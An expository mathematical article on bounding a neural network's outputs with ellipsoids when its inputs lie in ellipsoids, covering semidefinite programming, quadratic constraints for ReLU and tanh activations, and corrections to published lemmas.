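# Bounding a Neural Network's Output by an Ellipsoid When Its Inputs Lie in Ellipsoids

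## Ellipsoidal uncertainty and the problem of bounding a network's output

A trained neural network always produces the same output from the same input, but the input is often uncertain because a sensor adds noise, a file format discards detail or somebody tampers with the data. Reachability analysis, a part of neural-network verification, asks which outputs are possible when the input may lie anywhere in a given set. When that set is an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional counterpart of an ellipse, it is natural to look for a second ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) shows how to compute such an output ellipsoid for one uncertain input vector by convex optimisation. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab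 and Ruths, 2021) extends the calculation to several uncertain input vectors at once. Much of this work comes from control engineering, where a network may predict or steer a physical system and engineers want to know beforehand how much a noisy reading can change the result.

### Networks and ellipsoids

A feedforward network with L hidden layers turns an input vector x into an output f(x) by the steps

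x⁰ = x,

xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L−1,

f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

The superscripts are layer numbers, not powers. Each Wᵏ is a matrix of weights and each bᵏ a vector of biases, all fixed once training ends. The activation function φ acts on each coordinate separately, and each coordinate is one neuron. Both papers focus on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a number s to max(0, s), so positive numbers stay unchanged and negative ones become zero.

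The ellipsoid E(μ, Σ) is the set of points ξ with (ξ−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ξ−μ) ≤ 1, where μ is the centre and the shape matrix Σ is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that vᵀΣv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. The axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of Σ, and their half-lengths are the square roots of its eigenvalues. For example, E(0, diag(4, 1)) is an ellipse that reaches 2 units from the origin along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The volume is proportional to √det Σ (*Ellipsoidal Calculus*, the manual of a software toolbox for computing with ellipsoids). A later tutorial by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, uses P in place of Σ⁻¹, so a larger P means a smaller ellipsoid.

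An affine map y = Wξ + b turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid:

W·E(μ, Σ) + b = E(Wμ + b, WΣWᵀ).

For an invertible W, the proof substitutes ξ = W⁻¹(y−b) into the defining inequality. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which presents a faster verification method that works mainly with balls, gives an example. Take the matrix W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), no bias, and let the input lie in the unit disc E(0, I). The image has shape matrix WWᵀ, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are about 2.62 and 0.38, so the image is a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The determinant of WWᵀ is 1, so the area is unchanged. The smallest disc containing this ellipse has a radius of about 1.62, so using a disc would multiply the area by about 2.62 after a single layer.

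If W has more rows than columns, as in a first layer that maps two inputs to ten neurons, the image is flat. WΣWᵀ is then singular, so the definition above, which uses the inverse, does not apply as it stands.

The ReLU distorts the ellipse more. If we reverse the sign of the second row of W, which mirrors the ellipse so that it leans the other way, and apply a ReLU to each coordinate, the part of the ellipse in the positive quadrant stays where it is. Points with only the second coordinate negative move up onto the first axis, points with only the first coordinate negative move sideways onto the second axis, and points with both negative move to the origin. The result is a curved wedge with two spikes. The wedge meets the axes at 0.63 and 1.41, and the spikes extend along them to 0.71 and 1.58. This set is not convex, since the straight line between the tips of the spikes leaves it.

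### Semidefinite programmes

To bound such a set, we need to check that a quadratic inequality holds at infinitely many points, which we can do using positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, when vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This is equivalent to P having no negative eigenvalues, so we can check the inequality for all v with a finite computation.

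A semidefinite programme builds an optimisation problem on that condition. In the form that Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, give, one minimises a linear function cᵀz of unknown numbers z₁, …, zₘ subject to

F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ ⪰ 0,

where the F's are symmetric matrices that the user supplies. The constraint is a linear matrix inequality: the matrix depends affinely on the unknowns, and the unknowns must make it positive semidefinite (or negative semidefinite, after a change of sign). Ordinary linear programming is the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

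Finding the smallest disc around the tilted ellipse is a problem of this kind with one unknown, t. The ellipse E(0, Σ) fits inside the disc of radius √t exactly when tI − Σ ⪰ 0, where I is the identity matrix. With the numbers above, this condition becomes t² − 3t + 1 ≥ 0 and t ≥ 2.5. The smallest such t is 2.62, the square of the radius already found.

The feasible set is convex, meaning that if two choices of z satisfy the constraint, so does every weighted average of them. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Vandenberghe and Boyd describe interior-point methods whose worst-case effort grows polynomially with problem size. They give a rough rule of 5 to 50 iterations, each about as hard as a least-squares problem of the same size. This is encouraging for small problems but less so for a network, where the matrix has a row for every neuron.

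### Where input ellipsoids come from

One source of ellipsoidal sets is a hard limit on an error. If a sensor's error never exceeds r in length, the true value lies in the ball E(y, r²I) around the reading y. Unequal limits in different directions stretch the ball into an ellipsoid. For example, in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), a noise vector w with ‖w‖² ≤ ε enters the system through a matrix factor L of a covariance estimate Σ = LLᵀ. The disturbance Lw satisfies (Lw)ᵀ(εΣ)⁻¹(Lw) = ‖w‖²/ε ≤ 1, so it lies in E(0, εΣ).

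Some hard limits are not naturally ellipsoids. Work on image classifiers usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, which gives a box. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the smallest ball around that box has radius 28ε, so replacing the box with the ball would let a single pixel change by up to 28ε. The replacement is unnecessary because the same framework accepts other sets. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) states the problem for any bounded input set defined by finitely many quadratic inequalities, and an ellipsoid needs only one.

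The other source is random error. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded set contains it with certainty. The usual remedy is to choose a confidence level p, such as 0.95, and use a set that contains the random vector X with probability at least p. If X has mean μ and covariance Σ, the natural choice is a confidence ellipsoid E(μ, αΣ), with α large enough that the ellipsoid contains X with probability at least p.

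If X is Gaussian with n coordinates, α is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, because (X−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X−μ) is then a sum of n squared independent standard normal variables. In two dimensions at 95% this gives α ≈ 5.99. If only the mean and covariance are known, Fazlyab and colleagues take α = n/(1−p), from a many-dimensional form of Chebyshev's inequality. Navarro (2013), *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*, gives a short proof that rotates and rescales X−μ into a vector Y whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (X−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X−μ) equals YᵀY, and its average is the sum of n variances, which is n. Since YᵀY is nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds α with probability at most n/α. Setting n/α = 1−p gives α = n/(1−p).

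The price of knowing less is high.

| Coordinates n | Level p | α for Gaussian noise | α from mean and covariance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.84 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5.99 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 9.21 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 18.3 | 200 |

Volume grows with the power n/2 of α, so in the last row the second ellipsoid has more than 150,000 times the volume of the first. No proof can shrink it for all distributions, because the bound is attained by a random vector that equals its mean with probability p and otherwise lies on the surface of the larger ellipsoid. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports the common criticism that only such pathological distributions attain the bound. Navarro compares the two cases for n = 2 and α = 8, where Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a probability of at least 75% of staying inside the ellipsoid and a Gaussian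 vector stays inside 98% of the time. Ruling out odd distributions tightens the bound. For a single variable with a single-peaked distribution, a result of Gauss reduces the bound on the outside probability to four ninths of Chebyshev's. In practice the mean and covariance are estimated from data, and *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) treats that case.

### From the input region to the output

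A confidence region for the input is useful because it carries over to the output. Let Eₚ be a region that contains X with probability at least p, write f(Eₚ) for the set of all outputs from inputs in Eₚ, and let S be any set that contains f(Eₚ). Then

Pr(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ Pr(f(X) ∈ f(Eₚ)), because S contains f(Eₚ), and

Pr(f(X) ∈ f(Eₚ)) ≥ Pr(X ∈ Eₚ) ≥ p, because every input in Eₚ has its output in f(Eₚ).

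So S is a p-level region for the output. Fazlyab and colleagues give this argument as a lemma, and it doesn't depend on what f is. The second inequality can be strict because inputs outside Eₚ may give outputs inside f(Eₚ), which happens often when a ReLU network sends whole regions to zero. The remaining problem, finding a small set S that contains f(Eₚ), is geometric and doesn't involve probability.

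Computing f(Eₚ) exactly is hard. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network is an affine map for any fixed on/off pattern. The exact output set is therefore a union of pieces, one for each pattern that occurs in the input ellipsoid. The wedge with its spikes came from two neurons and four patterns. Fifty neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵, though far fewer may occur for a small input set. Fazlyab and colleagues note that even checking whether f(Eₚ) lies inside a given S is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Exact methods based on integer programming or logical solvers exist, and Fazlyab and colleagues judge them practical for small networks and small input sets in their tutorial.

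The alternative is an outer bound, a set that contains the true output set and is easier to compute. If the outer bound lies wholly inside the region that the engineer considers safe, so does every real output, and the network passes. If part of the bound lies outside that region, the check is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real output. In the wedge example, suppose that safety requires the two coordinates to sum to at most 2. The network is safe, because the largest sum that occurs is 1.58, at the tip of the longer spike. The rectangle from 0 to 0.71 and from 0 to 1.58 is a valid outer bound, but its far corner has sum 2.29, so a check based on the rectangle cannot confirm that the network is safe. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), a related paper by the same team, describes the same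 trade-off. The approach never passes an unsafe network, and the rate of false alarms depends on how tightly the bound fits. The excess of the bound over the true set is its conservatism, and most of the technical effort goes into reducing it, starting with the quadratic inequalities that replace each activation function.

Running the network on individual inputs takes far less computation. Monte Carlo sampling draws many random inputs and collects the outputs. The unscented transform passes a few deliberately chosen points through the network and computes a mean and covariance from the results. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that these methods scale to larger networks but object that they "lack formal guarantees". For example, let x be a standard normal variable and consider the single neuron f(x) = max(0, x−1). The simplest one-dimensional unscented transform evaluates f at x = −1 and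 x = 1, gets 0 both times, and so estimates an output with mean 0 and zero variance. The real output is positive about 16% of the time, and the 95% input interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, maps onto the interval from 0 to 0.96.

If the outputs for 10,000 randomly sampled inputs all land in some region, that is good evidence that the output rarely leaves it. But sampling cannot rule out a single bad input somewhere in the ellipsoid, which matters most when an adversary picks the input.

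### Several uncertain inputs

In many applications the input consists of several vectors, each with its own error. Hashemi and colleagues study a network that predicts a sensor's next reading from the current reading and the N readings before it. In their first example, a slider moves along a rotating beam and the sensor returns two numbers at each time step. The network has two hidden layers, of 10 and 2 neurons, and receives the current reading and one earlier reading, so it has four inputs and two outputs.

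Each reading is a true value plus Gaussian noise, with variances of 0.0214 and 0.0217 for the two coordinates and a covariance of 0.0112 between them. Multiplying this covariance matrix by 5.99, the value from the table, gives the shape matrix of the 95% ellipse. Its diagonal entries are 0.1282 and 0.1300, and the ellipse's longer half-axis is about 0.44. When centred on the true value, the ellipse contains the reading 95% of the time. Whenever it does, the same ellipse centred on the reading contains the true value. The engineer can therefore centre the ellipses on the readings, which are known, instead of the true values, which are not. All readings come from the same sensor, so the ellipses have the same shape matrix and only their centres change from one time step to the next.

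The network's input is then a stacked input x = (x₁, …, x_q), a vector formed by joining q = N+1 shorter ones, with each xᵢ in its own ellipsoid E(μᵢ, Σᵢ). The subscripts number the input vectors, and the superscripts number the layers. The output ellipsoid must contain the prediction for every choice of one point from each input ellipsoid. The slider example has q = 2. A second example in the same paper, with two water tanks, uses the current reading and three earlier ones, so it has four ellipses and an input of eight numbers. One could also enclose the whole stacked input in a single ellipsoid and use the 2019 method unchanged, but the bound would be somewhat looser.

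## Replacing activation functions by quadratic constraints

An affine map sends an ellipsoid to an ellipsoid, so only the activation functions make the output set hard to bound. Fazlyab and colleagues replace each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy.

From here on, let x stand for the vector that enters the activation functions, not for the network's input, and let y = φ(x) be the vector that leaves them. In a network with several layers, x joins the vectors Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ of all the layers. The points (x, φ(x)) form the graph of φ. With d neurons, φ satisfies the quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix Q with 2d+1 rows if

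vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every x, where v is the column vector (x, φ(x), 1).

The 1 at the end of v lets the same formula express linear inequalities such as y ≥ 0. Q needs both positive and negative eigenvalues. If it had no negative ones, every pair (x, y) would satisfy the constraint.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input x between −1 and 2, and we replace the equation y = max(0, x) with the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0, which allows any y between 0 and x. Every pair (x, y) that the ReLU produces satisfies this constraint, so a proof that y ≤ 2 for all allowed pairs also holds for the ReLU. But the constraint allows pairs that the ReLU cannot produce, such as x = y = −1. The allowed outputs therefore range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 2, and we can no longer prove that y ≥ 0. Adding more constraints that the ReLU satisfies can rule out more of these extra pairs.

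Control engineers have reasoned like this for decades. In the absolute stability problem, a linear system sits in a feedback loop with a nonlinear component, such as a valve, whose graph is known only to lie between two straight lines through the origin. The task is to prove that the loop is stable for every such component. Zames and Falb used the stronger assumption of a bounded slope in 1968, and in 1997 Megretski and Rantzer developed a general theory of integral quadratic constraints, which apply to whole signals over time. A network layer has no memory, so the neural-network version needs no integral. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that their definition also differs from the control one by the added constant.

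### The ReLU, one neuron at a time

For single numbers x and y, y = max(0, x) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy.

The equation is the same as y(y−x) = 0, so y is either 0 or x. If x is positive, y ≥ x rules out 0, and if x is negative, y ≥ 0 rules out x. In the plane, the equation gives the lines y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities remove the half of each line that is not on the ReLU graph.

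We then add these conditions together, each with its own multiplier:

λ(xy − y²) + ν(y − x) + ηy ≥ 0.

The multipliers ν and η must be nonnegative, because a negative factor would reverse an inequality. λ can have either sign, because xy − y² is zero on the graph. Doubling the sum and collecting the coefficients gives a matrix Q with rows (0, λ, −ν), (λ, −2λ, ν+η) and (−ν, ν+η, 0). The semidefinite programme that finds the output ellipsoid also solves for the multipliers.

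These three conditions describe the ReLU exactly, but the final bound is still loose because the semidefinite programme searches for one weighted sum of the conditions that proves the bound, rather than solving them neuron by neuron. A weighted sum of single-neuron conditions never contains a product of values from two different neurons, so it cannot capture how their values vary together. Further constraints can therefore help even when they add no new information about the ReLU.

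### Pairs of neurons

All the neurons use the same activation function, so (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) are two points on the same curve. The ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. The difference yᵢ−yⱼ therefore lies between 0 and xᵢ−xⱼ, which gives the repeated-activation constraint

(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Its multiplier λᵢⱼ must be nonnegative. The two neurons may be in different layers, so a network with 300 neurons has 44,850 of these constraints.

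If we expand the constraint and cancel the terms that vanish because yᵢ² = xᵢyᵢ and yⱼ² = xⱼyⱼ, we get

yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ) + yⱼ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

Each factor is nonnegative for a ReLU, so each product is too. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) reaches the same form by splitting every xᵢ into its positive part yᵢ and its negative part yᵢ−xᵢ. It also splits the inequality into two, one for each product, which gives the optimisation more freedom because each product can have its own multiplier.

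To write everything as one matrix, let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let

T = Σᵢ λᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ−eⱼ)(eᵢ−eⱼ)ᵀ.

Then Q has the block rows (0, T, −ν), (T, −2T, ν+η) and (−νᵀ, νᵀ+ηᵀ, 0), where ν and η are now vectors. For example, take two neurons with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = −1, λ₁₂ = 2, ν = (1, 0) and η = (0, 1). T has rows (3, −2) and (−2, 1), and Q is

| | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | 1 |
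|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁ | 3 | −2 | −6 | 4 | 1 |
| y₂ | −2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input x = (1, −1) gives y = (1, 0). With v = (1, −1, 1, 0, 1), vᵀQv = 4, which is nonnegative as required. All of it comes from the repeated-activation constraint, where (y₁−y₂)(x₁−x₂) − (y₁−y₂)² = 1, and multiplying by 2λ₁₂ gives 4.

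For the same x = (1, −1), the false output y = (0, 0) gives the value −2, so this Q excludes the pair. A single Q need not exclude every false pair. With ν₂ = 1 instead of 0, for example, the value would be 0 and Q would not exclude this one. The programme optimises over the whole family to find the Q that gives the smallest output ellipsoid. In this example T has determinant −1, so it is not positive semidefinite. The 2019 ellipsoid paper describes T as positive semidefinite, but the proof never uses this, and requiring it would needlessly restrict the λᵢ.

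### Why the pairwise constraint fails for differences

The repeated-activation constraint compares two neurons at a single input to the network, which is enough for bounding the output by an ellipsoid. It does not directly apply to the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that changing the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Lr, because that constant compares the network's outputs at two inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless uses the same idea to bound the Lipschitz constant, in a method called LipSDP.

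A Lipschitz bound compares two inputs to the network. Moving from one to the other changes the input of neuron i by Δxᵢ and its output by Δyᵢ. For each neuron separately, it is true that Δyᵢ(Δxᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0. Lemma 1 of the LipSDP paper also claims, for every pair of neurons, that

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)² ≤ (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)(Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ).

This is false because the points (Δxᵢ, Δyᵢ) and (Δxⱼ, Δyⱼ) don't lie on a common curve. The change in a neuron's output depends on its initial input as well as on the change in that input.

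*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives two counterexamples. In the simpler one, one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. Then Δx = (1.5, 1) and Δy = (0, 1), so the neuron with the larger input change has the smaller output change. The left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is −0.5. In matrix form, the expression that should be nonnegative equals −3. The paper prints −2, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.

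Their other counterexample shows the damage to a bound. The network has one input, two tanh neurons and one output, and computes

f(x) = −tanh(−x−1) + tanh(−x+1) − 0.5,

where x is the network's input again. It imitates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and its steepest slope is about 0.93. For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP certifies the bound L if the matrix with block rows (−L², W⁰ᵀT) and (TW⁰, −2T + W¹ᵀW¹) has no positive eigenvalue. Here W⁰ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W¹ = (−1, 1). If T has only the pairwise term, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), then TW⁰ = 0 and W¹ᵀW¹ = T. The lower right block becomes −T, which has no positive eigenvalue, and the condition holds for every L, however small. LipSDP would therefore certify that the output never changes, although f(0) is 1.02 and f(π/2) is −0.03.

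The two neurons have equal weights, so Δx₁ = Δx₂ for every change of input. The false constraint then forces Δy₁ = Δy₂, so the output, which depends on the difference between the two neurons, cannot change. The constraint for a single input does not have this problem. In the same network, x₁−x₂ is always −2, so y₁−y₂ lies between −2 and 0 and the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that contains all the real outputs.

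Pauli and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring T to be diagonal, which removes the pairwise terms. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also states the theorem with a diagonal T and notes that this differs from the original. The LipSDP paper reported that its version with all the pairwise terms gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. That version can certify bounds that are too small, so the close agreement is not evidence that it was accurate.

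Neurons can be coupled in a Lipschitz bound, but the inequality has to be different. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that

(Δx₁ − Δx₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If Δx₁ and Δx₂ have the same sign, Δy₁ and Δy₂ cannot have opposite signs, so both terms are nonnegative. If Δx₁ and Δx₂ have opposite signs, Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ Δx₁Δx₂ because each output change is no larger in magnitude than its input change. The left side is then at least (Δx₁)² + (Δx₂)².

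### Local bounds

The constraints so far hold for all x. Inputs from a given ellipsoid reach only part of the activation function's graph, so bounds on each neuron's input allow tighter constraints.

In the first layer these limits have an exact formula. If the network's input lies in E(μ, Σ) and a neuron has weight row wᵀ and bias b, its input ranges over

wᵀμ + b ± √(wᵀΣw).

If the input set is the unit disc, w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.8, the neuron's input lies between 0.09 and 1.51, so the neuron is always on. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each number, would start from the square around the disc and get a range of −0.2 to 1.8, which is too wide to show that the neuron is always on. In deeper layers the formula no longer applies, and interval arithmetic is the option that takes little compute.

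If a neuron is on for every input in the set, then y = x, so the inequality y ≥ x is an equality and its multiplier ν can have either sign. If the neuron is off for every input in the set, then y = 0, so the multiplier η of y ≥ 0 can have either sign.

| Condition | Multiplier | Undecided neuron | Always on | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² = xy | λᵢ | any sign | any sign | any sign |
| y ≥ x | νᵢ | ≥ 0 | any sign | ≥ 0 |
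| y ≥ 0 | ηᵢ | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | any sign |

If two neurons are both always on, their outputs differ by exactly as much as their inputs, so the repeated-activation constraint holds with equality. It also holds with equality if both are always off, because both sides are zero. In these two cases λᵢⱼ can have either sign, but if one neuron is always on and the other always off, it must be nonnegative. Allowing more multipliers can tighten the bound and never loosens it.

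Fazlyab and colleagues put these observations into Lemma 4 of their safety-verification paper, but the printed lemma contains an error. Lemma 3, the version that holds for all x, gives the middle block of Q as Q₂₂ = −2(diag(λ) + T), while Lemma 4 gives Q₂₂ = −2T. T contains only the pairwise terms in both lemmas, so Lemma 4 omits the λᵢ.

The block follows from the equation for a single neuron, which in Lemma 4 is (y − ax)(y − bx) = 0. The pair (a, b) is (0, 1) for an undecided neuron, (1, 1) for one that is always on and (0, 0) for one that is always off. Multiplying by −2λ and expanding gives

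−2λy² + 2λ(a+b)xy − 2λabx².

The coefficient of y² is −2λ in all three cases, so Q₂₂ = −2(diag(λ) + T) is correct for Lemma 4 as well. The proof printed with Lemma 4 also starts from this equation, but it has the pairwise inequality reversed.

The missing term makes the printed lemma false. For an undecided neuron with λ = −1 and all other multipliers zero, the point x = y = 1 satisfies y = ReLU(x). The corrected matrix gives −2 + 2 = 0 there, but the printed one gives −2, which wrongly excludes this pair. A programme that used the printed block with negative λᵢ could therefore return an ellipsoid that does not contain every possible output. The error probably comes from the ellipsoid paper, where −2T is correct because T includes the λᵢ. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) restates Lemma 3 with the full block.

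Undecided neurons benefit from local bounds too. If a neuron's output lies between l and u, then (y−l)(u−y) ≥ 0. With a multiplier δ ≥ 0, doubling and expanding this box constraint gives

−2δy² + 2δ(l+u)y − 2δlu ≥ 0,

which fits into Q because of the constant 1 in v. The neuron's input has a box constraint of the same form.

Khalife and colleagues go further and remove the decided neurons, those that are always on or always off, before they build the matrix. If a neuron is always off, they delete its row of weights, its bias and the column of the next weight matrix that multiplies its output. If a neuron is always on, they replace its ReLU with the identity. Only the undecided neurons then need constraints.

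Khalife and colleagues also tighten the limits themselves. Interval arithmetic assumes that each neuron in a layer can take its extreme value independently, and the resulting error grows with depth. Their method instead fixes a list of directions in each hidden layer, including at least the plus and minus direction of every neuron, and uses a semidefinite programme to bound the layer's output in each direction. Together these bounds describe a polytope. Linear programmes over the polytope then give limits for the inputs of the next layer, which are intersected with the limits from interval arithmetic. With tighter limits, more neurons may be decided, which makes the next layer's problem smaller.

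### Constraints for tanh

The tanh function has no exact quadratic description like that of the ReLU. Its graph is not on the boundary of a sector, the region between two lines through the origin, so all the multipliers below must be nonnegative. For one neuron there are two standard constraints:

y(x − y) ≥ 0, because tanh x lies between 0 and x, and

1 − y² ≥ 0, because tanh x lies between −1 and 1.

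The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so the repeated-activation constraint holds for pairs of tanh neurons as it does for pairs of ReLU neurons. The slope limit gives an extra constraint for any chosen point x₀, namely that tanh x − tanh x₀ lies between 0 and x − x₀. This constraint confines the curve to a sector, and Fazlyab and colleagues show the tanh curve enclosed by three such sectors.

The single-neuron constraints are loose away from zero. At x = 1 they allow any y from 0 to 1, while tanh 1 is 0.76. Limits on x tighten them. If x lies between −1 and 2, the ratio tanh(x)/x is never below tanh(2)/2 = 0.48, so y lies between 0.48x and x. The allowed range shrinks to between 0.48 and 1 at x = 1, and to between 0.96 and 1 at x = 2, where the upper limit comes from 1 − y² ≥ 0.

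### Every quadratic constraint for the ReLU

The repeated-activation constraint came from the slope of the ReLU, but other inequalities between neurons may also be valid. Vahedi Noori and colleagues used copositive matrices to describe all the valid ones that are quadratic forms without the constant 1. A symmetric matrix C is copositive if vᵀCv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, but the reverse is false. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive, but its quadratic form 2v₁v₂ is negative at v = (1, −1).

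The proof treats each on/off pattern separately. For a fixed pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with +1 for each neuron that is on and −1 for each that is off, and let v be the vector of absolute values |xᵢ|. Then x = Dv and y = ½(I+D)v. Let M be the matrix of a quadratic form in (x, y), and let R be the matrix that stacks D on top of ½(I+D). The form then equals vᵀ(RᵀMR)v. Since v can be any vector without negative entries, the form is nonnegative for all inputs with this pattern exactly when RᵀMR is copositive. The ReLU therefore satisfies the constraint defined by M if and only if RᵀMR is copositive for all 2ᵈ patterns.

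For one neuron, if M has rows (p, q) and (q, r), the condition is p + 2q + r ≥ 0 for the pattern "on" and p ≥ 0 for the pattern "off". The earlier constraint has p = 0, q = λ and r = −2λ, which satisfies both inequalities with equality for any λ, so λ can have either sign.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that only the ReLU and its mirror image min(0, x) satisfy every constraint in the complete set. The constraints cannot distinguish the two because a quadratic form without a constant has the same value at (x, y) and (−x, −y). Adding the linear condition y ≥ 0 excludes the mirror image.

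The complete set is too large for a network, since 20 neurons already give about a million patterns, and testing even one large matrix for copositivity is hard. Khalife and colleagues use a smaller family from the same paper:

2 Σᵢ κᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + wᵀCw ≥ 0, where w is the vector (y − x, y).

The κᵢ can have either sign because the terms they multiply are zero. The entries of w are never negative for a ReLU, so any copositive C gives a valid constraint. The repeated-activation constraint, rewritten as a sum of products, is a special case. So are the inequalities y₁y₂ ≥ 0 and (y₁−x₁)(y₂−x₂) ≥ 0, which don't follow from the slope argument.

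To make the calculation manageable, Khalife and colleagues first replace the condition that C is copositive with a stronger one that a semidefinite programme can handle, namely that C is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix N with no negative entries. Any such C is copositive, because wᵀCw is then the sum of two nonnegative terms whenever w has no negative entries. The stronger condition may exclude some copositive matrices, which can loosen the bound but cannot invalidate it.

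They then divide the undecided neurons into blocks and couple only neurons in the same block. With 300 neurons in one block, C would have 600 rows and 180,300 independent entries. Thirty blocks of ten neurons would have 6,300 in total. A block can contain consecutive neurons, even from different layers, or neurons of one layer whose weight rows point in similar directions.

### Constraints fitted to samples

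With tanh, the difficulty arises even for a single neuron. In May 2026, Khalife and colleagues published a method that constructs new constraints for such functions and then proves that they hold.

They look for a quadratic

q(x, y) = c₁x² + c₂y² + c₃xy + c₄x + c₅y + c₆

that is nonnegative on the curve and negative close to it on one side. They divide the range of x into overlapping intervals and fit at least one q for each. The fit uses sample points on the curve inside the interval, more points along the whole curve, and points off the curve that the constraint should exclude. A quadratic programme chooses the six coefficients so that q is at least a small margin above zero at the points on the curve and at least that margin below zero at the points off it. It can violate some of these conditions at a price, and it also penalises large coefficients. This is the same kind of problem as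 training a support vector machine to separate two classes of points.

The fitted q is only a candidate, since it may be negative between the samples. The proof uses sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. On the curve y = x², for example, the quadratic y − 2x + 1 is nonnegative because

y − 2x + 1 = (y − x²) + (x − 1)²,

where the first term is zero on the curve and the second is a square. In general, suppose that polynomial inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0 describe a set. If we can find sums of squares σ₁, …, σₘ such that q − σ₁g₁ − … − σₘgₘ is also a sum of squares, then q ≥ 0 everywhere on the set. Once we limit the degrees of the σ's, searching for them is a semidefinite programme.

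Since tanh is not a polynomial, Khalife and colleagues first approximate it on a short interval by a polynomial p with a proven error bound ε. They then show that q ≥ 0 on the band where |y − p(x)| ≤ ε. The band contains the tanh curve, so q is nonnegative on the curve too. They cover the range from −20 to 20 with ten intervals, using polynomials of degree seven on the eight inner ones and constants on the two outer ones, where tanh is almost flat.

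They fit candidates only on the left half of the range. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh x, each verified constraint q(x, y) ≥ 0 gives another valid one, q(−x, −y) ≥ 0. The final list has nine constraints: eight from the fitting and 1 − y² ≥ 0.

The list is valid only while every neuron's input stays between −20 and 20, which the user must first check with interval arithmetic. Khalife and colleagues also confirmed the tanh constraints with separate solvers for logical formulas, but they leave a full treatment of rounding errors in the verification to future work. The list uses nine multipliers per neuron, compared with two for the two standard constraints. Each constraint in the list involves only one neuron, so only the repeated-activation constraint can couple tanh neurons.

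## From one input ellipsoid to an output ellipsoid

The input ellipsoid gives one quadratic inequality, and the activation functions give many more. To bound the output, we have to deduce from these another quadratic inequality that confines f(x) to an ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues do this with the S-procedure, a method from control theory that goes back to work by Yakubovich around 1971.

### The S-procedure

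Let q₀, q₁, …, qₘ be quadratic functions of a vector v. We want to prove that q₀(v) ≤ 0 for every v that satisfies q₁(v) ≥ 0, …, qₘ(v) ≥ 0. The S-procedure looks for multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ ≥ 0 such that

q₀(v) + τ₁q₁(v) + … + τₘqₘ(v) ≤ 0 for every v.

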